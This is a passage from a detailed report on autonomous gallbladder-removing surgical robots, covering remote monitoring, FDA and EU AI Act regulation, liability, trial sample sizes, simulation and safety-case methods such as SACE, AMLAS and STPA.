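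Early warnings have the same difficulty. *Time to detection of serious adverse events* (2025) reports that severely abnormal readings first appeared a median of 42.8 hours before a serious complication. But if many patients who recover well also have such readings, the first one does little to identify who is in danger, however early it comes. Most alarms will be false when real trouble is rare, as with the catheter robot's failure predictor.

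*An Intraoperative Telemedicine Program to Improve Perioperative Quality Measures*, the pilot for the St Louis trial, suggests that clinicians in the tower could screen alerts so that only those that matter reach the operating room. This moves the alarm fatigue to the tower unless somebody also improves the alarms. In a trial summarized in the Society of Hospital Medicine's *Continuous Versus Intermittent Postoperative Monitoring on Surgical Ward Oxygen Interventions*, nurses rated every alert as informative, important, critical or false. A hospital could collect such ratings for a few weeks and then change the limits that cause the most false alarms.

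### What the staffing rules require

Britain and Australasia have a one-to-one staffing rule for patients who are still waking, and Britain also sets a minimum of two staff. Unbound Medicine's *The Post-anesthesia Care Unit* gives a looser ratio of one nurse to two or three routine patients, and one to one for patients with serious illness, complications or complex surgery. SALG's British safety advice, *Transfer from theatre to recovery*, requires an open airway, adequate breathing and a stable circulation before the patient leaves the operating room, and monitoring on the way.

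| Requirement | Could a remote watcher replace it? |
|---|---|
| One trained person per patient until the patient is awake | No, because a blocked airway needs hands within a minute or so |
| Two staff present while any patient is unfit for the ward | No, because one may be holding a mask while the other fetches drugs |
| Monitoring during transfer | Partly, if the sensors are portable, but an escort still has to manage the airway |
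| One nurse for two or three routine patients | Only some of the watching |
| Regular recording of vital signs | Yes, apart from attaching and checking the sensors |

Remote staff could also help decide when a patient can leave recovery, since that decision rests largely on readings and a conversation. Research on remote recovery care has started with this decision. A study completed in 2021, listed on the clinical trials website Syfrah, measured whether a telemedicine centre changed how soon staff judged patients ready to leave. A second Syfrah listing (2024) describes a study that finished in September 2025, with time spent in recovery as its main outcome. Shorter stays would save money, but neither study's main outcome measures whether remote monitoring prevents harm.

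### A workable arrangement

Each patient in a remotely watched recovery room would need a heart trace, a blood-pressure cuff, an oxygen sensor, a tube that samples carbon dioxide in the breath, and a camera. The carbon dioxide reading matters most for the airway, because it changes as soon as breathing stops, while the oxygen reading can take minutes to fall. But the sampling tube slips off easily, so the camera helps the watcher tell a loose tube from a patient who isn't breathing.

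The most urgent alarms should go straight to bedside staff without waiting for the remote watcher. The limits below are examples, and a hospital would have to test its own.

| Signal | Who receives it first | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No breath for 20 seconds | Bedside nurse and watcher together | Hands on the patient within 30 seconds |
| Oxygen below 90% for 30 seconds | Bedside nurse and watcher together | Nurse checks the airway within a minute |
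| Pulse rising and blood pressure falling over 15 minutes | Watcher | Nurse examines the patient within five minutes, and the watcher calls the surgeon |
| Brief dip or loose sensor | Watcher | No call unless it persists |

The number of patients one person can watch depends mainly on the alerts. Suppose each patient produces four alerts an hour that each take the watcher 45 seconds to check. One patient then takes up 5% of the watcher's time. If alerts arrive at random, the average wait before the watcher gets to a new one is *us* / [2(1 − *u*)], where *u* is the share of time the watcher is busy and *s* is the length of a check.

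| Patients per watcher | Share of time busy | Average wait for a new alert |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 50% | 23 seconds |
| 15 | 75% | 68 seconds |
| 18 | 90% | 203 seconds |

One person could manage ten patients but not 18, even though the workload would be less than double. Halving the number of alerts per patient would let one person watch 20 patients instead of ten without increasing the average wait for a response, so a hospital should fix its alarms before hiring more watchers. The St Louis tower could follow 54 rooms because each had its own anaesthetic clinician, so a missed alert in the tower rarely left a patient unobserved.

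The watcher also needs some authority. At a minimum, the bedside nurse should have to go to the patient when the watcher calls, even if the nurse then disagrees about the treatment. The watcher should be able to summon an anaesthetist or surgeon without asking permission, and to delay a patient's move to the ward.

Remote monitoring works only if staff on site respond quickly. OR Manager's *Postanesthesia Care* reports that Vanderbilt University Medical Center cut its response time to recovery-room emergencies from nine minutes to two by educating staff, clarifying their roles, standardising how they alert the anaesthetist and running repeated drills. Saving those seven minutes helps far more than detecting an emergency a few seconds sooner. Even two minutes is too long for a patient with a blocked airway and little oxygen in reserve, so the nurse at the bedside must be able to lift the jaw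 and use a mask before help arrives.

The savings in staff would be small. In a recovery room with ten patients, the four who are not yet awake would need a nurse each. The other six would need three nurses if each nurse cared for two patients, or two nurses if remote watching made it safe for each to care for three. The hospital would employ one fewer nurse but one more person to watch remotely. *The Case for Telemedicine-Enhanced Nighttime Staffing in a Neuro-ICU* similarly reports that a neurological intensive-care unit employed four fewer physicians when it adopted telemedicine at night, but added two nurse practitioners.

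## What regulators ask and how many operations would prove it

Neither the United States nor the European Union expressly forbids robots from operating without a surgeon, but neither has an approval route written for such robots. In both, such a robot would probably fall into the highest risk class and need a clinical trial. Showing that it injures the main bile duct no more often than surgeons do would take at least 1,300 operations, and a randomised comparison with surgeons would take about ten times as many.

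### Approval in the United States

The FDA sorts devices into class I (low risk), class II and class III (high risk). Most class II devices need 510(k) clearance, which requires the manufacturer to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The FDA often grants this clearance without a clinical trial, which partly explains why only 19 of the 49 robots in Lee's review came with clinical data.

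The manufacturer of an autonomous gallbladder robot would have trouble finding an equivalent older device, which it would need to use the 510(k) route. Surgeons steer the da Vinci when they remove gallbladders with it, and ROBODOC, which cuts by itself, cuts only bone. The manufacturer also can't use that route if the new technology raises different questions of safety from the older device.

The other two routes are De Novo classification and premarket approval. De Novo is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and the water-jet robot AquaBeam took this route in 2017. Premarket approval is for class III devices, and the manufacturer has to show safety and effectiveness with its own evidence, which nearly always includes a trial. Sedasys went through this process. Khanna and colleagues note that most surgical robots licensed in the past decade were class II, and suggest class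 III for more autonomous ones. Class III seems more likely for a robot that can cause a fatal injury with no surgeon there to prevent it.

For a device with serious risks, the FDA and an ethics board must both approve the trial itself before the first patient has surgery.

### Approval in the European Union

EU law sorts medical devices into four classes (I, IIa, IIb and III). Robots that a surgeon steers are typically class IIb. An independent organisation called a notified body, rather than a government agency, checks the manufacturer's evidence and issues the certificate. Manufacturers of class III devices normally have to run a clinical investigation.

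Rule 22 is the rule most likely to put an autonomous robot in class III. It covers treatment devices with a built-in diagnostic function that largely determines what the device does to the patient. The Medical Device Coordination Group (2021), a committee of national regulators, gives automatic defibrillators and closed-loop anaesthesia systems as examples.

No surgical robot is on that list, and a manufacturer could argue that the rule doesn't apply. Under the guidance, closed-loop systems use sensors of the patient's physiology to reach a physiological state, such as a blood sugar level. A camera that finds a duct may not count as such a sensor. The consultancy Johner Institute reads the term more broadly in *Closed-loop systems* and counts many autonomous systems as closed-loop. A robot sold with an automatic anaesthetic machine would probably be class III anyway, because of the drug pump.

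The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. An AI system that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is "high-risk" if the device must be assessed by a notified body. Manufacturers' associations wanted one set of rules for medical devices, but lawmakers refused, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*. A surgical robot will therefore have to satisfy both the AI Act and the medical device rules.

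The AI Act's duties do not apply to medical devices yet. In July 2026 the European Union postponed them by a year, to 2 August 2028, mainly because the technical standards and guidance were late. A manufacturer that sells the first unit of a model before the duties start can keep selling that model without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. This gives manufacturers a reason to launch early and then avoid improving the robot, even though its software needs frequent correction.

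The rules may change again before 2028. The European Commission's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) proposes simpler device rules and a change to the list of product laws that the AI Act covers. Taylor Wessing expects the AI Act to play only a limited role for medical devices under the proposal. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from these checks, but the concern is reasonable for a robot that operates without a surgeon.

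### The duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to a legal limit on surgical autonomy. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override it and stop it. The oversight must match the system's risk and level of autonomy.

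The article doesn't require the overseer to be a surgeon or to be in the room. A remote surgeon watching one robot could probably satisfy it, but a surgeon watching ten might not, because each screen would go unwatched most of the time. A level 5 robot would by definition not need an overseer, but it could comply only if somebody was watching and able to stop it.

Two of the overseer's powers are hard to apply to surgery. The overseer must be able to reverse the system's output, but nobody can reverse a cut. The stop button must let the system "come to a halt in a safe state", but there may be no safe state if an artery is torn. A manufacturer could meet the article's aim by having the robot ask for approval before each cut and designing the stop so that the instruments keep their grip.

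The amended law also allows the Commission to limit some AI Act duties, including the human oversight duties in Article 14, where device law already protects patients equally well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify these limits. The Johner Institute points out that the device regulation's general safety requirements don't explicitly address closed-loop systems, so the oversight duties would be hard to replace for autonomous devices.

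### Standards for surgical robots

Manufacturers usually show that they meet the law by following technical standards. Several standards apply to surgical robots, but none sets a limit on how often a robot may cut the wrong duct.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Finding hazards and reducing their risk | The manufacturer chooses the limit for acceptable risk |
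| IEC 62304 | Developing and maintaining medical software | How a learned policy behaves with unfamiliar anatomy |
| IEC 80601-2-77 | Basic safety and performance of surgical robots | Surgical judgement |
| IEC 60601-1-10 | Machines that control a patient's physiology, such as drug pumps | Steering an instrument |
| IEC TR 60601-4-1 | Describing and assessing a device's degree of autonomy | It is guidance, with no pass mark |

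Khanna and colleagues want regulators to fill this gap with common measures for autonomous robots, a clear path to trials that measure patients' outcomes, and rules for reporting failures after the robots are sold.

### Who would be liable

US and EU law both presume a responsible clinician. In the United States, surgical robots are prescription devices, so only a licensed practitioner may use or order them. In the EU, a hospital must assign oversight of a high-risk AI system to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

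When a surgeon injures a patient today, the patient can sue the surgeon or hospital for negligence. If the robot was defective, the patient can also sue the manufacturer. Without a surgeon, more of the liability would fall on the manufacturer and the hospital, but in the United States the manufacturer may be hard to sue. The Supreme Court held in Riegel v. Medtronic (2008) that premarket approval blocks many claims under state law, unless the manufacturer broke the FDA's own requirements. In 1996 the Court had allowed such claims for devices cleared through 510(k), a less strict route. A patient injured by a robot with premarket approval could therefore have no surgeon to sue and a weaker claim against the manufacturer.

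US manufacturers can also usually meet their duty to warn patients by warning the doctor. That rule makes little sense if no doctor chooses or controls the treatment. In Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical (2017), a case about the da Vinci, Washington's Supreme Court ruled that the manufacturer also had to warn the hospital. Other courts could use the same reasoning for an autonomous robot.

The EU is moving liability towards manufacturers. Its new product liability directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers defects introduced by a manufacturer's updates. The patient doesn't have to prove negligence, and a court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove.

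Suppose a robot marks the main bile duct for cutting, a remote surgeon approves it after a glance, and the local team takes 20 minutes to respond to the injury. The patient might have a claim against the manufacturer for the mark, the surgeon for the approval and the hospital for the delay, and each would have good reason to blame the others. In *The robotic PIANO* (2026), a framework for dividing control in robotic surgery, Marano, Barone and colleagues suggest deciding in advance who may start, veto and hand over each function, and who answers for it. Nobody has tested the framework in practice, but a hospital needs to settle these matters before the first operation. It also needs someone to obtain consent, since Khanna and colleagues want patients to know how much of the work a person will do.

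### How many operations without an injury

SRT-H, the robot that clips and cuts gallbladder ducts, succeeded on all eight gallbladders in its test. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding on all eight. Eight successes therefore rule out failure rates above 31% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

If a robot has no failures in *n* operations, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate, *p*, satisfies (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. For large *n*, *p* is close to 3/*n*. Ruling out a failure rate of 0.3% or higher at this confidence level therefore takes about 1,000 operations with no failures.

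A reasonable starting point for bile-duct injury is the 0.23% rate among US Medicare patients who had keyhole gallbladder removal. Medicare mainly covers older people, so the rate for all patients may differ. A robot would need about 1,300 operations without a bile-duct injury to show that its rate was below 0.23%, and more if any injuries occurred.

| Bile-duct injuries observed | Operations to rule out 0.3% | To rule out 0.23% | To rule out 0.1% |
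|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 2,100 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 2,100 | 2,700 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 3,500 | 4,600 | 10,500 |

A robot exactly as safe as the Medicare surgeons would have a 5% chance of completing 1,300 operations without an injury. Even a robot with an injury rate of 0.1%, less than half theirs, would have a 27% chance. A manufacturer would therefore have to plan for several thousand operations.

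The patients also have to resemble those the robot will treat later. If a tenth of the 1,300 had badly inflamed gallbladders, the evidence for that group would come from only 130 operations, and an injury rate as high as 2.3% would still be plausible. The robot's approval should probably exclude such patients until there is more evidence.

Researchers can learn more from fewer patients by measuring hazards as well as injuries. Suppose the robot marks each cut and a surgeon must approve it. If the robot marks no wrong tube in 300 operations, its rate of wrong marks is probably below 1%. If surgeons catch all 29 wrong marks that researchers plant in a separate test, they probably miss fewer than 10%. Multiplying these two limits gives an injury rate below 0.1%, from 329 observations instead of 3,000.

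The shortcut assumes that the two errors are independent, and they may not be. Anatomy that misleads the robot may also mislead the surgeon, and surgeons who know they are being tested will look more carefully. The shortcut could justify moving to a larger trial but can't replace one.

### A trial against surgeons

Comparing a robot's injury rate with a surgeon's would require a trial that randomly assigns patients to one or the other, because counting the injuries the robot causes doesn't show what would have happened to the same patients under a surgeon. The trial would need far more patients than the count alone.

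Suppose the robot and human surgeons both have a true injury rate of 0.23%, and the trial has to rule out that the robot's rate is twice as high. With the usual significance level and an 80% chance of success, each group needs about 7.85 × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² patients, where *p* is the injury rate and *d* is the largest acceptable difference. Here *p* and *d* are both 0.0023, so each group needs about 6,800 patients and the whole trial needs about 13,600. German surgeons remove about that many gallbladders in a month.

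Proving that the robot is better takes still more patients. If it halved the injury rate, the trial would need about 41,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

The choice of *d* matters as much as the number of patients. The telesurgery trial needed only 72 patients because it allowed a difference of ten percentage points in a broad measure of success. The same margin for bile-duct injuries would allow a robot to injure one patient in ten.

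A trial could use fewer patients if it measured a combined outcome, such as any serious complication within 30 days. But this would count bile-duct injuries together with more common problems such as infections. A robot that caused fewer infections but more bile-duct injuries could then look equivalent to a surgeon, even though a bile-duct injury is usually much worse than an infection.

### What simulation can add

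Simulating thousands of operations would be much cheaper than performing them, but the results are useful only if the simulator predicts what happens on the real robot. Researchers from NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins, including some of SRT-H's developers, tested this with *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK*.

Traditional simulators use equations to calculate how tissue moves, and they handle soft tissue poorly. Cosmos-Surg-dVRK is instead a video model trained on recordings of a research da Vinci robot. Given a camera image and a policy's next 12 planned movements, it generates the 12 frames that should follow, just over a second of video. The policy plans its next movements from the last generated frame, and the cycle repeats. A second program then classifies the finished video as a success or failure.

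The team tested three general-purpose robot policies, each at two stages of training, on four sewing tasks with a practice pad. They ran each policy ten times per task on the real robot, then started simulations from the same first images. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.72 when people judged the simulated videos and 0.76 when the automatic judge did, where 1 would be perfect. With human judges, it was 0.84 for tying a knot but only 0.47 for passing the needle between the instruments.

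The simulator also overestimated success rates, by 14 percentage points with human judges and 15 with an automatic judge. In some videos, a needle jumped into a gripper that had missed it. An error of 14 points doesn't matter much when choosing between a policy that succeeds 40% of the time and one that succeeds 80%, but it makes the simulator useless for showing that an injury rate is below 0.23%.

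Much of the overestimate came from the training data. A version trained without failed attempts overestimated success by 32.5 points. This is worrying for gallbladder surgery, because the recordings contain successes and recoveries but no complete failures. They also come from dead tissue, so the model has not been trained on any examples of arterial bleeding.

The gallbladder test was too small to show whether the robot is safe. A version of SRT-H that used only the endoscope succeeded in seven of nine trials on the real robot and eight of nine in the simulator. In simulated failures, the scissors missed the duct or cut the wrong tube.

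Those failures may be the most useful output, since simulated successes prove little and a simulated wrong cut gives engineers a specific situation to recreate on the real robot. Some of the failures will turn out to be false, because the simulator also showed needles falling from a perfect grip. Simulation can help developers discard bad policies and find dangerous situations before they use animals or patients, but the team regards tests on real robots as essential for the final check.

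### Why an update weakens the evidence

Suppose a robot completes 1,300 operations without a bile-duct injury, and the manufacturer then retrains its software to handle fatty tissue better. The new version has not yet performed any operations. Engineers can often show that a change to ordinary software affects only one function, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour everywhere, including on anatomy that it used to handle well.

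Better test scores don't guarantee a safer policy. As a team in Seoul retrained more of its appendix-removal policy, the usual score improved but the policy became more dangerous in simulation.

Frequent updates make the problem worse. If a group of hospitals performs 1,200 robotic operations a year and the software changes every three months, each version completes only 300. Even with no injuries, the evidence for any one version would only just rule out an injury rate of 1% or higher, and 1% is more than four times the Medicare rate. Refusing all updates would also be a mistake, because some correct dangerous faults.

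US law lets a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what harm each could cause. If the FDA approves the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The AI Act has a similar provision for systems that continue to learn after sale.

For a gallbladder robot, a plan might let the developers retrain the part that recognises the phase of the operation. The new version would have to do at least as well as the old one on several thousand recorded operations never used for training, then run in two operating rooms for a month. The part that chooses where to cut would stay unchanged, so the earlier evidence for it would still apply. Using the robot on badly inflamed gallbladders would probably need a new application, because it would change which patients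 the robot treats.

### From the first patient to a registry

Surgeons already have a framework for introducing new operations in steps, called IDEAL after its stages of idea, development, exploration, assessment and long-term study. *The IDEAL Robotics Colloquium* (IDEAL Collaboration, 2024) announced a version for surgical robots, which groups the stages into early development (0 to 2a), comparison (2b and 3) and long-term monitoring (4). Marcus, Ramirez and Khan (2024) stress in *The IDEAL framework for surgical robotics* that comparisons must account for learning curves and use standard outcomes.

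The patient numbers and stopping rules below are hypothetical examples for a gallbladder robot, not part of IDEAL. In stages 1 to 3, a surgeon is at the table and approves every cut.

| Stage | What happens | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| 0: preclinical | Simulation, dead tissue and living animals | The robot cuts one wrong tube |
| 1: first patients | Five carefully chosen patients | There is one serious injury or one uncommanded movement |
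| 2a: development | 50 patients, while engineers still change the robot | The surgeon has to veto a second wrong cut |
| 2b: exploration | 500 patients in several hospitals, with the design fixed | There is a third bile-duct injury |
| 3: assessment | A randomised trial against surgeons | An independent committee finds an excess of injuries that chance is unlikely to explain |
| 4: long-term study | A registry of every operation, sorted by software version | One version causes ten bile-duct injuries in 2,000 operations |

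A stopping rule has to allow for chance. If the robot's true injury rate were 0.23%, a rule that ended stage 2b at the first injury would end it early about two times in three. Waiting for the third injury would end it early only 11% of the time, but would still do so 88% of the time if the true rate were 1%. Every injury should lead to a pause and an investigation, even if it doesn't end the study.

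These stages leave out the most important step for surgery without a surgeon, which is moving the surgeon away from the table. Results gathered with a surgeon at the table depend partly on the errors that the surgeon prevented. Moving the surgeon to another room, and later to another city, changes the treatment, so each move should start again with a few patients. The makers of Sedasys removed the anaesthetist gradually in this way. The registry should therefore record where the surgeon was and which software the robot was running.

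### Which surgeon the robot has to match

The law doesn't settle what a robot should be compared with. In a 510(k) application, the manufacturer compares it with an older device. For premarket approval, regulators weigh its benefits against its risks and don't require it to outperform any particular surgeon.

The average surgeon is the most natural standard, because most patients can't choose the best one. But if surgeons had an average injury rate of 0.23% and a robot with the same rate replaced them all, patients of the best surgeons would be in more danger and patients of the worst would be safer, while the total number of injuries stayed the same.

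Experienced robotic surgeons have reported injury rates of 0.1% or less, which suggests a stricter standard. One argument for it is that every copy of a robot has the same weaknesses, so a single flaw can injure patients in hundreds of hospitals before anyone notices. However, most human surgeons would fail this standard. Insisting on it would deny a safer option to patients whose surgeons are below average. It would also raise the number of injury-free operations needed as proof from 1,300 to 3,000.

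A surgical robot should be compared with the best care that the patient could realistically get, including a transfer to another hospital. Suppose that 3% of patients with no surgeon on site come to serious harm while they wait, and that a robot would seriously harm 1%. The robot looks better than waiting, but it looks worse if an ambulance could take those patients to a surgeon who seriously harms 0.5%. If the comparison left out transfers, a hospital could lower the standard for its robot by not hiring a surgeon.

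The fairest rule is probably to compare the robot with the surgeons who would otherwise treat the same patients, and to publish results separately for easy and difficult cases. A weaker standard could be justified in hospitals where patients have no alternative, if they know about it and agree. Khanna and colleagues' demand that a robot meet a real clinical need is easiest to satisfy in those hospitals, but they are also the least able to cope when the robot fails. Repairing a cut bile duct usually takes a specialist surgeon, so the injury could do far more harm in a hospital without one than in the hospitals that ran the trial.

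## A safety case for one complete operation

Suppose a hospital wants robots to remove gallbladders, with a standby team nearby and surgeons supervising from elsewhere. Its safety case would need evidence for every stage, from choosing the patients to checking on them at home. Trials and drills already provide evidence for some stages, but there is almost none for the dissection that exposes the duct and artery, so nobody could complete the safety case today.

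### The top claim

The hospital's claim might be:

> At this hospital, this version of the robot can remove the gallbladder from adults aged 18 to 65 who have gallstones but are otherwise healthy, whose gallbladder is not inflamed, and who have had no earlier surgery near it. At most 1 in 1,000 of these patients has a major bile-duct injury. Deaths and other serious complications within 30 days are no more common than when the hospital's own surgeons perform keyhole surgery on similar patients.

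The claim also depends on the staff. An anaesthetist and two nurses are in the room, and a standby surgeon can reach the patient within a minute. A remote surgeon watches only this robot and approves every clip and cut.

The limit of 1 in 1,000 comes from *The difficult laparoscopic cholecystectomy*, a review that puts major bile-duct injuries at 0.1% of planned keyhole operations and 0.3% of emergency ones. Including minor injuries raises the rate for planned operations to 0.4%, so the claim has to define the injury as well as the rate. *Bile Duct Injury During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Bidarmaghz, Sabat and colleagues, 2024) gives a range of 0.08% to 0.3% from large studies.

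A poorly chosen comparison would make the claim much weaker. The Medicare rate of 0.23% includes high-risk patients. For low-risk patients, *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* reports rates of 0.15% with keyhole surgery and 0.47% with a surgeon-controlled robot. A hospital that accepted only low-risk patients but kept the 0.23% limit would tolerate about 50% more injuries than keyhole surgery causes in such patients. If it used the rate for surgeon-controlled robots as its limit, it would tolerate about three times as many as keyhole surgery causes.

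Some of the surgeons may still have been learning to use the robots. *Robotic versus laparoscopic surgery in hepatobiliary procedures* reports concerns about bile-duct injuries during early adoption of robots. Mukadam and colleagues also cite a 2025 review of more than a million non-elective procedures that found no significant difference in bile-duct injuries. Keyhole surgery on similar patients is therefore the safer basis for comparison.

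### From claims to evidence

To build a safety case, engineers break the top claim into smaller claims until each is small enough to test. They give an argument for why the smaller claims together establish the larger one, and support the smallest claims with evidence, such as a trial or a drill. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes this notation, which has separate symbols for claims, arguments, evidence, assumptions and context.

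The claim that the robot doesn't cut the main bile duct could rest on two smaller claims: that the robot rarely marks that duct for cutting, and that somebody stops it when it does. Tests on recorded operations could support the first. To test the second, testers could plant wrong marks and check whether somebody stops the robot. The argument must also cover both failures happening in the same patient.

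An autonomous system needs a more detailed safety case than a tool does. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) points out that people are good at filling in the details of a loosely defined goal, but the developers of an autonomous system transfer those decisions to a machine. A surgeon removing a gallbladder doesn't need a written rule against pulling hard on a fragile one, but a robot's developers must cover this in its rules or training data.

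Researchers at the University of York have written two guides to building a safety case. SACE covers a whole autonomous system, and AMLAS covers the parts that learn from data.

*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) splits the top claim into two parts, that the system is safe inside its operating envelope and that it remains safe if it ends up outside. The second part matters in gallbladder surgery because the team may find inflammation only after the camera is in. SACE also allows a smaller envelope after a fault. In one example, an insulin pump that loses contact with the patient's records is not allowed to change the dose until contact returns or staff act. Similarly, a gallbladder robot that lost contact with its remote surgeon could be allowed to keep holding tissue but not to clip or cut it.

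SACE doesn't define how safe a system must be. It describes a UK consultation on driverless cars in which none of three proposed standards won a majority: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who causes no accidents, or safer than the average driver.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out six stages for assuring a machine-learned component. Developers define what the component must do for safety, turn that into measurable requirements, check the training data, train the model, test it on new data and test it again inside the full system. In the paper's example, a car must identify pedestrians, so the box its software draws around a pedestrian can be at most 10% too large in any dimension. For a gallbladder robot, "do not clip the wrong duct" might become a requirement that every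 proposed clip is on the gallbladder's own duct and at least 5 millimetres from the main duct.

The third stage would show that the training data for the gallbladder robot SRT-H don't represent the patients the claim covers, because the data come only from dead tissue with normal anatomy.

Both guides have gaps that matter here. SACE doesn't explicitly cover several autonomous systems working together, such as a surgical robot and an anaesthetic machine. AMLAS concentrates on models that learn from labelled examples, especially classifiers. SRT-H also learns from examples, but it produces movements, and each movement changes the next image it receives. A small error can lead it into situations that no test image showed.

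### Finding the hazards

Before writing the smaller claims, the hospital needs a list of what could go wrong. Asking only how each component might break misses accidents in which every component works. For example, a robot can mill bone exactly to plan while the operation damages muscle that the plan left out.

In *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support*, Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds of hazard in MammoBot, a prototype that uses two robot arms to support people who lack the upper-body strength to hold the positions needed for a breast X-ray. Staff can't hold the patient themselves because of the radiation. With help from radiographers and a spinal injuries charity, the team divided the session into eight steps, from starting the system to releasing the patient.

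They then used two methods. The first, SHARD, applies five guide words to each step. The robot may fail to act (omission), act without a reason (commission), act too early, act too late, or act with a wrong value, such as too much force.

The second method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe control actions, meaning commands that could lead to a hazard. A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when needed, it is given when dangerous, it comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or it lasts too long or stops too soon. The team applied STPA to the people involved. For example, a radiographer might take the X-ray before checking that the patient was steady, or a patient might move before the robot had returned to a safe position.

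Many of the hazards came from bad timing or misunderstanding rather than equipment failure. The team tightened all 19 of its original requirements and added eight. For instance, the X-ray stays locked until the patient's posture is stable, the arms are still, the patient agrees and the radiographer confirms. After an interruption, the system must recheck the posture, the planned movement and the patient's readiness before continuing. The team worked from a model of the session and from expert opinion, so it doesn't yet know how well these rules prevent harm.

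STPA works for machines as well as people. The table applies it to cutting the gallbladder's duct.

| How the command is unsafe | Robot: "cut" | Remote surgeon: "approve the cut" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The operation stalls with the patient under anaesthetic | The robot waits, still pulling on the gallbladder |
| Given when dangerous | The scissors cut the main bile duct | The surgeon approves a mark on the wrong duct |
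| Wrong time or order | The robot cuts before the clips are secure | The surgeon approves from a delayed picture |
| Wrong duration | The scissors stop halfway through | The approval stays valid after the tissue has moved |

The last entry implies that a surgeon's approval of a cut should expire after a few seconds, or immediately if the tissue or the camera moves. Designers could easily overlook this requirement, but without it, the scissors may close on something the surgeon never saw if the gallbladder slips after the approval.

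### Eight branches

The hospital can now divide its top claim into eight branches.

| Branch | Evidence so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting patients: each patient is inside the operating envelope | Trials of bone-milling robots and anaesthetic machines used strict entry criteria | A reliable way to find abnormal ducts before the robot starts |
| Access and dissection: the robot exposes the duct and artery without injury | Very little, since people did this before SRT-H started | A success rate for a robot doing it in living tissue |
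| Clipping and cutting: the robot closes and cuts the right tubes | SRT-H finished all eight test gallbladders | Tests with bleeding, breathing and an attached main bile duct |
| Anaesthesia: the patient stays asleep and stable | Closed-loop machines kept measurements on target at least as well as anaesthetists | Tests in emergencies and with a surgical robot connected |
| Detecting failure: a monitor warns in time | A catheter robot's monitor caught nearly every failure in simulation | A monitor that works in living patients with few false alarms |
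| Fallback: people can finish the operation | Teams in drills undocked robots in well under a minute | The time a surgeon who wasn't watching needs to take over |
| Recovery: staff notice complications and treat them | Bedside nursing is well established, but two large trials found no benefit from remote advice | Follow-up that finds bile-duct injuries after the patient goes home |
| Hand-offs: control and information pass safely between stages | Japanese telesurgery guidelines require a console that records each change of control | Tests of hand-offs between machines, and from a robot to a standby surgeon |

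The top claim depends on all eight. Good evidence about anaesthesia can't make up for missing evidence about dissection, because a torn bile duct harms the patient however well the anaesthetic went. In the meantime, a manufacturer could make a narrower claim, in which a surgeon does the dissection and the robot only clips and cuts. That case would be much easier to complete, but the surgeon would still do the hardest part.

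Patient selection needs a safety margin because inflammation has no sharp boundary. In one of SACE's examples, a farm robot that can work in rain but not snow can't detect exactly when sleet becomes snow. In another, a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 kilometres an hour is limited to 12. If tests showed that the surgical robot could handle gallbladder walls up to 4 millimetres thick, the hospital might accept only patients whose walls are no thicker than 3 millimetres.

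Hand-offs need their own branch because one stage can work well and still not leave the next stage what it needs. Suppose the dissection software reliably clears 10 millimetres of duct, and the clipping software is reliable when it has 15 millimetres. Both would pass their own tests, but the robot might have no room for the third clip.

*A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial checklist. It sorts 361 requirements from 14 sources into six broad types. One type covers the information the human and the robot each need, and another covers who controls what, including who may authorise a restart after a failure. A standby surgeon needs both information and control, since knowing where the bleeding is doesn't help if the software still controls the instruments. When the researchers tried the checklist on 448 other requirements, 36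 didn't fit.

Handing control to a person also takes time. SACE cites around 35 seconds for a driver to steer steadily after taking over an automated car. Unlike the driver, who is already in the seat, the standby surgeon first has to reach the operating table.

### Positioning, ports, instruments and swabs

Four jobs in the operating room have had little attention so far, and people would probably have to do most of them.

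The first is positioning the patient. For a gallbladder removal, staff usually tilt the table so that the head and right side are higher, which lets the bowel fall away from the gallbladder. A badly positioned arm can suffer nerve damage, and a patient who slides can pull against ports that the robot is holding still. MammoBot does something similar when it supports a person's upper body, but its patients are awake and can tell it to stop. An anaesthetised patient can't report a numb arm, so nurses should do the positioning and check it after every tilt.

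Placing the ports is more dangerous. The first port is the riskiest because the bowel and major blood vessels are close behind the abdominal wall and the camera isn't inside yet. When a robot removed rabbits' appendixes in Seoul, a surgeon placed the instruments beforehand.

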